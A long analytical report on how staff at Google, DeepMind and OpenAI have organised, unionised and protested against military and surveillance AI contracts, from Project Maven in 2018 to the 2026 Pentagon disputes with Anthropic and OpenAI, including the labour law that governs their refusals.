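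Aiken and colleagues' findings look very different from those of the survey of machine learning researchers in which 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons. The two surveys sampled different people, but the questions also differed. Aiken and colleagues asked about working for the military, while the machine learning researchers answered a question about one particular use of their work. Many people seem willing to work for the military but not on everything it might want.

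An "any lawful use" clause makes it hard to act on the distinction between objecting to a customer and objecting to a use. The clause commits the company to a customer without naming a use, so employees who would refuse to build an autonomous weapon may have no particular task to refuse when the company signs. If such a task comes later, it may be classified, and only a few people may know about it.

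Both surveys also predate today's models and contracts. Recent evidence comes mostly from what staff have done. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 600 Google employees signed a letter against the company's Pentagon deal in April 2026. About 3,000 had opposed Project Maven eight years earlier. Fewer employees may have objected in 2026, or more of those who objected may have been afraid to sign. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened staff's bargaining power, which at least partly supports the second explanation.

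Neither kind of evidence can show whether a refusal would spread. If 7% of a 1,000-person laboratory feel extremely negative about military work, those 70 people are easily enough to start a chain of refusals. Whether it would continue depends on the people next most willing to refuse, whom a survey would probably record as neutral.

### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters have come closest to forming a permanent organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which retells a WIRED report, their push began in February 2025, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped a pledge in its ethics guidelines not to use AI for purposes such as weapons. Google's agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026 made the push more urgent.

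In early May, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition, which would make the employer negotiate with the union on behalf of a defined group of staff. The percentage doesn't show how many members there were, and Google pointed out that staff as a whole had not voted.

The CWU and a larger union, Unite, then wrote to management and gave it ten working days to recognise them voluntarily or agree to mediated talks. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, the staff wanted Google to stop the US military and Israel from using its AI, restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance, and set up an independent ethics body. They also wanted each employee to have the right to refuse to contribute to a project on moral grounds.

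The last demand, a right to abstain, differs from the others because Google could grant it and keep every contract. It would protect people who object, but the company could give their work to others. It would restrain Google only if so many people used it that a project ran short of staff. But it would lower everyone's threshold for refusing, since employees could decline a task without risking dismissal.

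DeepMind's leaders rejected voluntary recognition in a letter of 19 May, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). They offered to continue discussions through Acas, Britain's public mediation service for workplace disputes. A spokesperson quoted in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) described the rejected request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", leaving out the military contracts that had prompted it.

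The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that management had left the talks to its personnel department, which treated them as a box-ticking exercise. Tom Hewett, a Google DeepMind spokesman, replied that the company had acted in good faith and had listened to both supporters and opponents of a union.

On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the independent tribunal that decides union recognition disputes in Great Britain. Bot Mutiny reports that the application covers roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles. The organisers emailed all UK staff the same day, saying they wanted "a say in how AI is developed and deployed".

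The ballot had still not taken place by 1 December. Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that staff would vote soon and that the union would represent 1,200 people if it won. The organisers hoped for a turnout above 50%.

Recent changes in the law have made it easier for a union to win recognition. According to the government notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*, a union no longer has to show in advance that most of the workforce is likely to support it, and it needs only a simple majority of those voting. Previously, the yes votes also had to equal at least 40% of everyone in the group, including those who didn't vote. In a group of 1,200 where 600 people vote, a union used to need at least 480 yes votes and now needs 301.

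Only 10% of the group must already belong to the union when it applies. But a union that loses a ballot can't apply again for substantially the same group for three years, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's guidance, *Statutory Recognition*. The process can also be slow. The CWU applied in May 2025 to represent staff at an Apple shop in Cambridge, and in June 2026 the committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) declared that the union was not entitled to recognition.

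A ballot solves much of the coordination problem. Everyone votes at once and in secret, so nobody has to go first, and they all learn from the result how many colleagues agree. The organisers have also tried to protect individuals by avoiding a public leader, and told Steinhorn they were inspired by the "faceless" student movement in Serbia. Anonymity makes it harder for a company to single anyone out, but it also deprives the campaign of famous names.

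Sofia Liguori, a researcher who had taken part in the union effort, resigned because she believed DeepMind's military contracts did not ensure human oversight of decisions to kill. Her public departure drew attention to the campaign, and employees told Steinhorn that the bad publicity may have made management more cautious. But when she left, the union also lost a vote and someone willing to act early.

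Computer Weekly reports that DeepMind staff around the world were considering "research strikes", in which they would abstain from work that would significantly improve core products such as Gemini. Strikers would risk less than by walking out, because they would continue their other work. Gemini would keep running, and the damage would appear in later versions. Liguori thought that companies couldn't withstand a strike by the people who maintain their models, but added that staff were not close to one.

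Other unions are now recruiting at Google too. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that British law has given unions a right of access to workplaces since 30 October 2026, and that Google has agreed to let the union Prospect meet staff in its UK offices. Prospect wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI into its workplace. Its campaign may get more of Google's staff used to the idea of a union, but many of those who join may have no interest in military contracts.

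### What a recognised union could bargain over

Even if the union won the ballot, Google would not have to discuss its work for the Pentagon. For a union recognised this way, *Schedule A1* to the main British statute on unions defines collective bargaining as negotiation over pay, hours and holidays, unless both sides agree to add other subjects. The employer has to negotiate on these subjects but doesn't have to accept the union's proposals. A recognised union also has a right to be consulted about training.

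According to Steinhorn, Google's management has told the organisers that they may bargain over hours and holiday pay but not over which projects to work on. Management is right that the compulsory part of the process doesn't cover the choice of projects. Even Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asked employees to support bargaining only over "Pay, Hours & Holidays". Google would have to agree to discuss a moral right of refusal, and staff would have to give it a reason to agree.

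Researchers could try to refuse jointly by striking. A British union can call a strike without being recognised by the employer, but if the strike is outside a "trade dispute", the employer can sue the union and ask a court to stop the strike. The statute's *Part V Industrial action* requires a trade dispute to relate "wholly or mainly" to matters such as terms of employment or the allocation of work.

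In *British Broadcasting Corporation v Hearn* (1977), union members at the BBC had threatened not to transmit the Cup Final by satellite, because viewers in South Africa would be able to watch it and the union opposed apartheid. The Court of Appeal did not accept that this was a trade dispute. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it might have become one if the union had asked for a contract term releasing members from broadcasts to South Africa and the BBC had refused to agree or negotiate.

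The DeepMind staff's demand for a right to abstain closely resembles the clause Denning described, while their demand that Google stop serving the American and Israeli militaries looks more like the original protest.

Parliament has since narrowed the definition. When Denning wrote, a dispute only had to be connected with employment matters, but since 1982 it has had to relate "wholly or mainly" to them. The next year, the Court of Appeal applied this test to telephone engineers who refused to connect a private competitor to the network. As XpertHR's *Industrial action* explains, the judges read the union's documents and letters and concluded that it probably could not prove the dispute was about redundancies rather than its political objections to government policy. Google's lawyers could use the CWU's statements about military contracts in the same way. A research strike would therefore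 be safer if staff called it over the right to abstain and that really were its main purpose.

### What deters people from refusing

American employees have less legal protection. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together to improve their pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Objecting to a customer, or to how that customer uses a product, isn't clearly protected. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a dispute over renewing their union contract, had handed out leaflets that criticised the quality of their station's programmes but didn't mention the dispute. American employees therefore also have a stronger legal case if they link an objection to their own duties.

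The Act also excludes supervisors, and many leading researchers run teams. It generally does not protect employees who stay at work and on the payroll while refusing part of the job, which is roughly what a research strike would involve. Google fired protesting employees in 2024, showing that a large AI company was willing to use its freedom to fire people.

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report wrongdoing, but a government demand may be legal. Current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that these laws focus on illegal activity while many AI risks are not yet regulated. A California law in force since January 2026 protects some employees of frontier AI companies who report catastrophic risks, but it excludes risks arising from the federal government's lawful activity.

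California also bars employers from punishing a worker for refusing to take part in something illegal. An engineer could rely on this if a surveillance order broke the law, but would have to judge its legality before refusing and might be wrong. The rule would not protect an engineer who refused a lawful order because they thought it immoral. Someone who told the press about a classified project could also be prosecuted.

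Contracts discourage people as well. Liguori published DeepMind's employment agreement for researchers, which forbids them for life from expressing negative opinions about the company. She found no other frontier company with such a strict clause. After Liguori's campaign, DeepMind was considering changing the clause in existing contracts, Steinhorn reported. British law overrides such a clause when a worker makes a legally protected disclosure, such as reporting a crime, but not when a worker raises an ordinary moral objection. DeepMind has also barred some departing employees from working elsewhere in the industry for up to a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025).

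Shares can have an even stronger effect. Employees who leave or are dismissed usually lose any shares that have not yet vested. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, or risk losing shares that had already vested. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox exposed it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

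The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

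None of the three was refusing a government demand, so the case doesn't show how OpenAI would treat someone who did. It is still relevant to refusal because their colleagues may have learned from it. If OpenAI's account is right, employees can disagree as much as they like provided they protect confidential information, but if the researchers are right, even contact that is part of someone's job can get them fired.

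Colleagues who can't tell which account is right have reason to be careful about what they tell outsiders. That caution would make it harder to arrange a joint refusal across companies, because the organisers would have to tell people at rival companies what their own employer had agreed to build.

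## What did staff at Google and OpenAI win before 2026?

Despite these deterrents, staff at Google and OpenAI acted together several times between 2018 and 2024, and sometimes won within days. The US government was at most a customer whose contract Google could turn down, and in one case the vice president sided with the protesters. Because the government wasn't compelling the company in any of these cases, managers were free to give staff what they wanted.

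### Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to identify people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage with AI. Google joined that September through a contractor, ECS Federal, to conceal its role, according to The Intercept (2018). Most staff outside Google's cloud division learned of the contract five months later, when colleagues began asking about it on internal message boards.

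Google employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive, asking that Google cancel Maven, a Pentagon AI project, and publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The first 3,100 signers included dozens of senior engineers, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). The total later passed 4,000, or about 5% of full-time staff.

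The letter warned that Maven would damage Google's brand and "its ability to compete for talent" (reproduced in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*). It didn't threaten a strike or mass resignation. About a dozen employees then resigned. Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. More than 700 academics also signed a letter against the contract.

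On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not seek another Maven contract. She said the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). But Google kept working on Maven under the existing contract until March 2019.

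Google gave up little money. Its executives had described Maven to staff as a $9 million contract, though the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Even $250 million was less than 0.2% of Alphabet's 2018 revenue.

A week after Greene's announcement, Google published AI principles in which it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, for other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. These limits were much narrower than the ban on warfare technology that staff had requested. Google could arguably have taken on another project like Maven under this wording by saying that the software's main purpose was to help analysts sort through video.

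The Pentagon continued without Google. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reviews a history of Maven by the journalist Katrina Manson. After Google's contract ended, the Maven team went on using Google's algorithms, which another company maintained. That stopped in early 2020, when Apple bought the other company and ended its Maven work. Microsoft and Amazon were willing to take Google's place, and the data company Palantir built Maven's main software platform. American forces used that platform to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

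The protest may still have slowed Maven down. Kraus calls it a major setback. One member of the Maven team argued that the ten civilians killed by an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone footage. Nobody can check this, and Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. But an army can still fight without a tool it has been denied, and it may fight less accurately.

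### The Group of Nine

A smaller refusal came first, early in 2018, when nine engineers in Google's cloud division declined to build a security feature called an air gap, which physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed it to win sensitive military work. Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) describes the engineers as influential. After hearing their objections, Google's top technical executive, Urs Hölzle, said the feature would be postponed, according to one person there. Another said the group had reduced the feature's scope.

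According to the longer version of the Bloomberg report in Gulf Times, the air gap was not very difficult to build, and Google could easily have replaced the nine engineers who refused to do it. Their influence seems to have come from their reputation. Like-minded colleagues treated them as heroes, and current and former employees said the boycott helped start the protests against Maven. Forcing the work through would have risked a much larger dispute.

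In October 2018 Google also dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles, and that it lacked some of the required government certifications. Staff had helped to bring about the principles, and may have contributed to the lack of certifications by delaying the air gap. These gains lasted only a few years. Google now sells an air-gapped version of its cloud, and in 2022 it won a share of the $9 billion contract that replaced JEDI.

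### Dragonfly

Google was also developing Dragonfly, a search engine for China that would block results about subjects such as democracy and peaceful protest. Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about it before the press revealed it in August 2018. More than 1,400 employees then signed a letter asking for an ombudsman to review the ethical issues, The Intercept (2018) reported. Google had published its own principles two months earlier, but the employees wrote that "Ethical Principles on paper are not enough", as quoted in BuzzFeed News' *Google Employees Are Organizing To Protest The Company’s Secret, Censored Search Engine*.

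Jack Poulson, who worked on Google's search systems, resigned. In November a group of employees publicly demanded that Google drop Dragonfly, and the engineer Liz Fong-Jones started a fund for colleagues willing to strike or resign. It attracted $100,000 in pledges within three hours, and Fong-Jones offered to match that sum, according to The Register (2018). Fong-Jones also threatened to leave on 1 February, giving up about half a million dollars in stock options, if managers pressed the security and privacy teams to approve Dragonfly. Other employees circulated a memo supporting the project.

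Google's privacy team may have done more than any of the letters. Dragonfly's engineers had been studying searches that people in China typed into a website Google owned. Company rules required the privacy team to review such work, but nobody had told the team. When the team found out from the press, it confronted the executives in charge, who then barred the engineers from using the data. Without the data, the engineers could not make the results accurate, and Google moved several groups of them to other projects, according to The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018).

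A few people whose approval a project needs can stop it without a mass movement, but they depend on management respecting the rules. Yonatan Zunger, a former Google engineer who worked on Dragonfly, said its leader did not think the privacy, security and legal teams should be able to question his decisions.

The protesters also had support from Washington. Vice President Mike Pence called on Google to end Dragonfly immediately, according to *Leaked Transcript of Private Meeting Contradicts Google's Official Story on China* (Gallagher, 2018). Google was giving up a market it hoped to enter, so it lost no existing revenue.

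Staff found it hard to confirm that they had won. In March 2019, according to TechSpot (2019), some reported that colleagues had made about 900 changes to Dragonfly's code since December, which Google dismissed as "wholly inaccurate speculation". That July a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated the project (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing*, 2019). Google has not launched a censored search engine in China since. A foreign government would have found it even harder than employees did to confirm that the project had stopped.

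### The 2018 walkout

The largest protest was about working conditions. On 1 November 2018, about 20,000 Google employees and contractors stopped work over the company's handling of sexual harassment. The New York Times had reported that Google paid a departing executive $90 million after finding a sexual misconduct accusation against him credible. He denied the accusation. The protesters wanted an end to forced arbitration, which sent employees' complaints to a private arbitrator instead of a court. They also asked for equal pay and an employee representative on the board.

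Taking part in the walkout carried little risk on the day, because Pichai had told staff that the company would support those who joined. Within a week Google ended forced arbitration for harassment claims, and in 2019 it did so for all disputes with its full-time employees. It did not give staff a seat on the board. Two of the organisers later said that managers had retaliated against them, which Google denied, and both left in 2019. The main gain, the end of forced arbitration, has lasted, and Congress extended it nationwide in 2022 by letting people take sexual harassment claims to court even if their contracts required arbitration.

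### Google prepares for the next protest

Google's managers also learned from 2018. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, recalls in Nolan (2026), *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that the company then began to "crack down on internal communication" and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Employees had learned about Maven through internal discussion, so objections were less likely to spread when they had fewer places to talk.

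In 2019 Google also fired four employees who had been active in protests. It accused them of breaking its data security rules, and they said it was punishing them for organising.

By 2021 Google was seeking Pentagon cloud work again. Michael Brown, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, suggested that Google's leaders were now better prepared for a fight with staff. He said a well-organised group had caught them "flat-footed" in 2018, and that the protesters were fewer than Google's military veterans and their families (quoted in Fortune, 2021). Since 5% of staff signed the Maven letter, it doesn't show that most employees wanted Google to leave the project. But few employees campaigned publicly to keep the contract, so managers had little reason to fear that ending it would drive people away.

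### Nimbus and the DeepMind letter

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Israeli officials said at the time that its terms would prevent the companies from cutting off service because of a boycott. A foreign government had apparently noticed that such pressure could make a supplier withdraw, and guarded against it.

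Some employees objected to the contract from the start, and the war in Gaza added to their anger. On 16 April 2024, dozens of them held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, to demand that Google drop the contract. In Sunnyvale they occupied the office of the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people that night. Google fired 28 employees the next day and, by the organisers' count, about 50 in all. Google said everyone it fired had taken part in disruption, while the organisers said some had only been standing nearby. Google kept the contract, and Pichai told staff that the company was a business and not a place to "debate politics".

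A month later, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed an internal letter. They asked the company to investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were using its technology, cut off any that were, and set up a body to prevent such use in future. They said their concern was not about any particular conflict. They did not threaten to stop work or resign.

In August, signatories told TIME magazine that they had received no meaningful response. Google said publicly that it followed its AI principles. Less than six months later, it removed the principles that mattered most to the signatories.

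### The end of the weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its promises not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported. The promises had lasted six years and eight months. In Google's *Responsible AI*, DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and Google executive James Manyika explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that countries were competing to lead in it. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies sharing democratic values should work with governments to support national security.

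Google still promises to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. But employees can no longer point to a kind of work that Google has ruled out, as they could under the old wording, because Google now weighs each case itself.

McKay's *Google Shifts AI Policy, Removes Weapons and Surveillance Restrictions* reports that employees protested the change. Tracy Pizzo Frey, who had spent five years putting the 2018 principles into practice at Google Cloud, wrote "The last bastion is gone" in a post quoted by VentureBeat. Google did not restore the restrictions, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose.

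Staff could do little to prevent the change, because Google did not need skilled labour to delete two lines from a web page. They could only refuse the work that followed, and much of that was already under way. There is also no sign that the government forced Google to act. This is a warning to foreign governments that a company can drop a pledge its staff won, as an ordinary business decision, once the protest has died down.

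### OpenAI's staff and its board

OpenAI's staff made the most powerful threat, on behalf of their chief executive, Sam Altman. On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Three days later, employees published a letter demanding that the directors reinstate him and resign. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. They said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had just agreed to hire Altman and had assured them of jobs for everyone.

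The signers included Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director who had helped remove Altman. Late on 21 November, the board agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors gave up their seats. Altman was still running OpenAI in 2026.

Staff had money at stake as well as loyalty. They were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. Microsoft said it would match their pay. Some employees later told Business Insider that they had not really wanted to work at Microsoft, but the directors could not know how many would go. If most had left, the board would have had hardly anyone to run the company.

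The result casts some doubt on the idea that staff make a company's pledges more credible. OpenAI had told the public that its non-profit board would put the mission ahead of profit and could overrule the company's managers. When the board used that power, the staff defeated it. Supporters of the staff say the directors had explained their decision badly and nearly destroyed the company, but the employees' collective refusal still removed a check on OpenAI's management.

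OpenAI's staff had revolted over Altman's firing, but they did not do the same when the company loosened its rules on military work. In January 2024, less than two months after his return, OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, though it kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons.

A few months later, a much smaller group got OpenAI to drop its departure terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company and expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Vox reported the terms on 17 May. Altman apologised the next day, and within a week OpenAI told former employees they could keep their shares and that it was releasing most of them from the promise.

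Kokotajlo had already resigned, so he could not pressure OpenAI by withholding his labour, and the pressure came from publicity. Every employee with shares had a reason to want the terms gone, and OpenAI had little to gain by defending them. Removing the terms also made later refusals easier, because people could resign and explain why without risking the shares they had already earned.

### What separated wins from losses

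| Protest | Alternative employer | Staff's own money or rights | Cost to the company of agreeing | Senior support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of Nine, 2018 | Plenty of jobs, no joint offer | Not at stake | A delay in seeking military work | Influential engineers | Feature postponed or reduced |
| Maven, 2018 | Plenty of jobs, no joint offer | Not at stake | A small contract | Dozens of senior engineers | Contract not renewed, weapons pledge until 2025 |
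| Dragonfly, 2018 | Plenty of jobs, and a strike fund | Not at stake | A possible new market | Privacy team | Project ended |
| Walkout, 2018 | Nobody threatened to leave | At stake | Private handling of complaints | Chief executive allowed it | Forced arbitration ended |
| OpenAI board, 2023 | Microsoft, for everyone | At stake | The directors' own seats | Nearly all leaders | Altman reinstated |
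| Nimbus, 2024 | Fewer jobs after layoffs | Not at stake | A contract that was hard to leave | No senior executive | About 50 dismissed |
| DeepMind letter, 2024 | Rivals hiring, no joint offer | Not at stake | Military customers | None known | No meaningful response |
| OpenAI departure terms, 2024 | Leading objector had already left | At stake | Very little | Altman apologised | Terms dropped |

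Staff won all three disputes in which their own money or rights were at stake. People with no strong opinion about ethics will join out of self-interest, and managers more readily believe a threat when the people making it would gain from carrying it out. Researchers who refuse surveillance work to protect strangers abroad don't have this advantage.

Only OpenAI's staff had an employer ready to hire all of them, when Microsoft offered to do so in 2023. The offer removed most of the risk of leaving and kept the group together. Researchers who refused a government demand would find such an offer harder to get, because a rival that hired them as a group might face the same demand, and Microsoft sells heavily to the US government.

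Google could also have afforded to lose Nimbus, which was worth less than 1% of its annual revenue even before Amazon took its share. But dropping it would have meant breaking an agreement with a government, and other customers might have wondered whether Google would abandon them too. Google could let the Maven contract expire instead of breaking it. Employees therefore seem to have a better chance of stopping a contract before the company signs it or when it comes up for renewal. If negotiations are secret, employees can't object before the company signs.

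Support from senior staff helped at Google in 2018 and was overwhelming at OpenAI in 2023, but it doesn't guarantee that staff will win. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed the April 2026 letter against Google's classified work for the Pentagon, according to The Next Web, but Google went ahead with the work.

Eight protests are too few to show which of these advantages matters most, especially because several tend to occur together. The public record also leaves out objections that managers quietly accepted or ignored.

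### An early forecast

Belfield assessed the first of these protests in January 2020, when staff had mostly been winning. Belfield attributed their success to a shared culture and the shortage of AI specialists, and expected their influence to shrink but probably not disappear. The Maven protest, Belfield wrote, had "temporarily paused, and perhaps lastingly complicated" the relationship between the American military and technology companies. The pause did prove temporary, at least at Google.

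Belfield's main worry about bargaining power was that universities would train more specialists, making each one easier to replace. This has not yet happened to leading researchers. Belfield cited salaries of $300,000 to $500,000 for specialists with little or no experience, and researchers at frontier companies now typically earn far more. Yet Google's staff had less success against military contracts in 2024 than in 2018, so scarcity alone can't explain why they won the Maven dispute.

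Belfield's other condition, cohesion, explains more. Belfield warned that the AI community might become less united as it grew and its members no longer all spent years at the same small conferences, and that those who favoured working with the military might be more united. OpenAI's staff were almost unanimous in backing Altman, and no protest against military work had nearly as much support. Still, about 5% of the relevant workforce signed each of the Maven and DeepMind letters, and only the Maven letter succeeded. The biggest change was at Google, which by 2024 wanted the military's business more and had practice in resisting its staff.

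Four years before the dispute over OpenAI's terms, Belfield also noted that confidentiality agreements stopped technology workers from speaking out even after they left. Belfield expected Google to be more sensitive to protest than Palantir, because Google depends on the goodwill of consumers while Palantir serves a few large clients. Maven's history supports this, but Google's sensitivity did little to restrain the Pentagon. Google's staff could block their own company's part in the project, but the work passed to a company with less reason to listen to protesters.

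## What happened when the Pentagon pressed AI companies in 2026?

When Google's staff opposed Project Maven, Google could refuse the Pentagon and lose only the business. By 2026 refusing had become riskier. On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, adopted an AI strategy. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services within 180 days. He wanted models without company rules "that may limit lawful military applications", and he wanted the armed forces to have each new model within 30 days of its public release. The Pentagon would therefore keep needing the people who build the models.

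In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes for the military. The companies agreed to brief officials, run simulated crises with them and refine models for uses such as intelligence analysis and autonomous systems, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents obtained through a lawsuit. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to move more of their models onto its classified networks, where Anthropic's Claude was the only one in use.

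### The ultimatum to Anthropic

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until Friday evening to let the military use Claude without restrictions. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), the Pentagon threatened either to cut ties and designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on priority defence orders, to make the company adapt Claude to military needs. Before the meeting, a defence official admitted that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now".

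Pentagon officials told Axios that they did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or rush autonomous weapons into service. They worried that a supplier with its own rules might question an operation at a critical moment. Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic had already raised concerns with its partner Palantir about Claude's role in the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei denied it and said the company's red lines had never interfered with the Pentagon's work.

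In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February and gave a separate reason for each red line. He argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology, since US agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anybody's life. He also argued that current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to help make them reliable.

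Anthropic's red line on surveillance would have done little to protect foreigners. It covered only domestic surveillance, and Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. However firmly Anthropic held to it, a European government could not have relied on the red line to protect its citizens.

The penalties began on 27 February, when President Trump ordered all federal agencies to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, as Newswav reported. The administration also announced the designation, which became formal in March. The military and its contractors had six months to stop using the company's products. The government did not carry out its threat to invoke the Defense Production Act. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and a federal judge overturned the designation in August.

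Anthropic's refusal didn't immediately end the military's use of Claude. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept, US Central Command used Claude to help identify targets in Iran despite the ban. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. If the chief executive can't tell how the military uses a model, most of his staff can't either, so they have no chance to refuse a particular use.

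### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI, and either company could undercut Anthropic by accepting the terms. Before Anthropic's deadline, staff at both companies tried to prevent this by publishing an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They hoped their leaders would "put aside their differences and stand together" against letting the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

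The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). They verified each signature but let signers hide their names from the public. Staff could therefore see how many colleagues agreed with them, but managers could identify only some of the signers.

The letter had just over 200 signatures on the evening of 26 February. Two days later, 573 Google employees and 93 OpenAI employees had signed, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). The total had reached nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Fortune (2026). The Google signers on 28 February were about 0.3% of the nearly 200,000 people at Google's parent company, and the OpenAI signers were roughly 1% of OpenAI's staff. The share was probably higher among those who build the models, but the overall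 share at Google was far below that of the 2018 Maven letter, which about 5% of Google's full-time employees signed.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared to side with the signers. In a memo to staff on 26 February, he said OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic and called the dispute "an issue for the whole industry". He also said he would try to reach his own agreement with the Pentagon for classified work, and he reached one the next day.

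Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, thought the companies could have "closed ranks" but instead let the administration play them off against one another. The letter's organisers had hoped to prevent this by showing each company's staff where the others stood. The signatures did show that, but they did not bind Altman, and the signers had only expressed a hope.

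### OpenAI's contract

Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* that Altman told an all-hands meeting on the afternoon of 27 February that an agreement was emerging. He announced it late that night, hours after Trump's order against Anthropic, so staff who disliked the deal had almost no time to object before it was done.

The next day OpenAI published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract let the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes", but barred the models from directing autonomous weapons on their own wherever a law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, this clause does not stop a model from directing it.

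The contract also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but this left a gap for information the government buys. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that agencies can legally buy huge amounts of data from brokers and have AI analyse it, which could amount to mass surveillance.

OpenAI argued that its protections went beyond the contract's wording. It would run the models only in the cloud, so nobody could install them on a drone, and it would keep control of its own safety filters. It said the contract referred to the relevant laws and policies as they stood, so later changes would not loosen the limits. OpenAI employees with security clearances would also stay involved. The company said these measures together gave stronger guarantees than Anthropic's original contract. Amodei called OpenAI's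 approach "safety theater".

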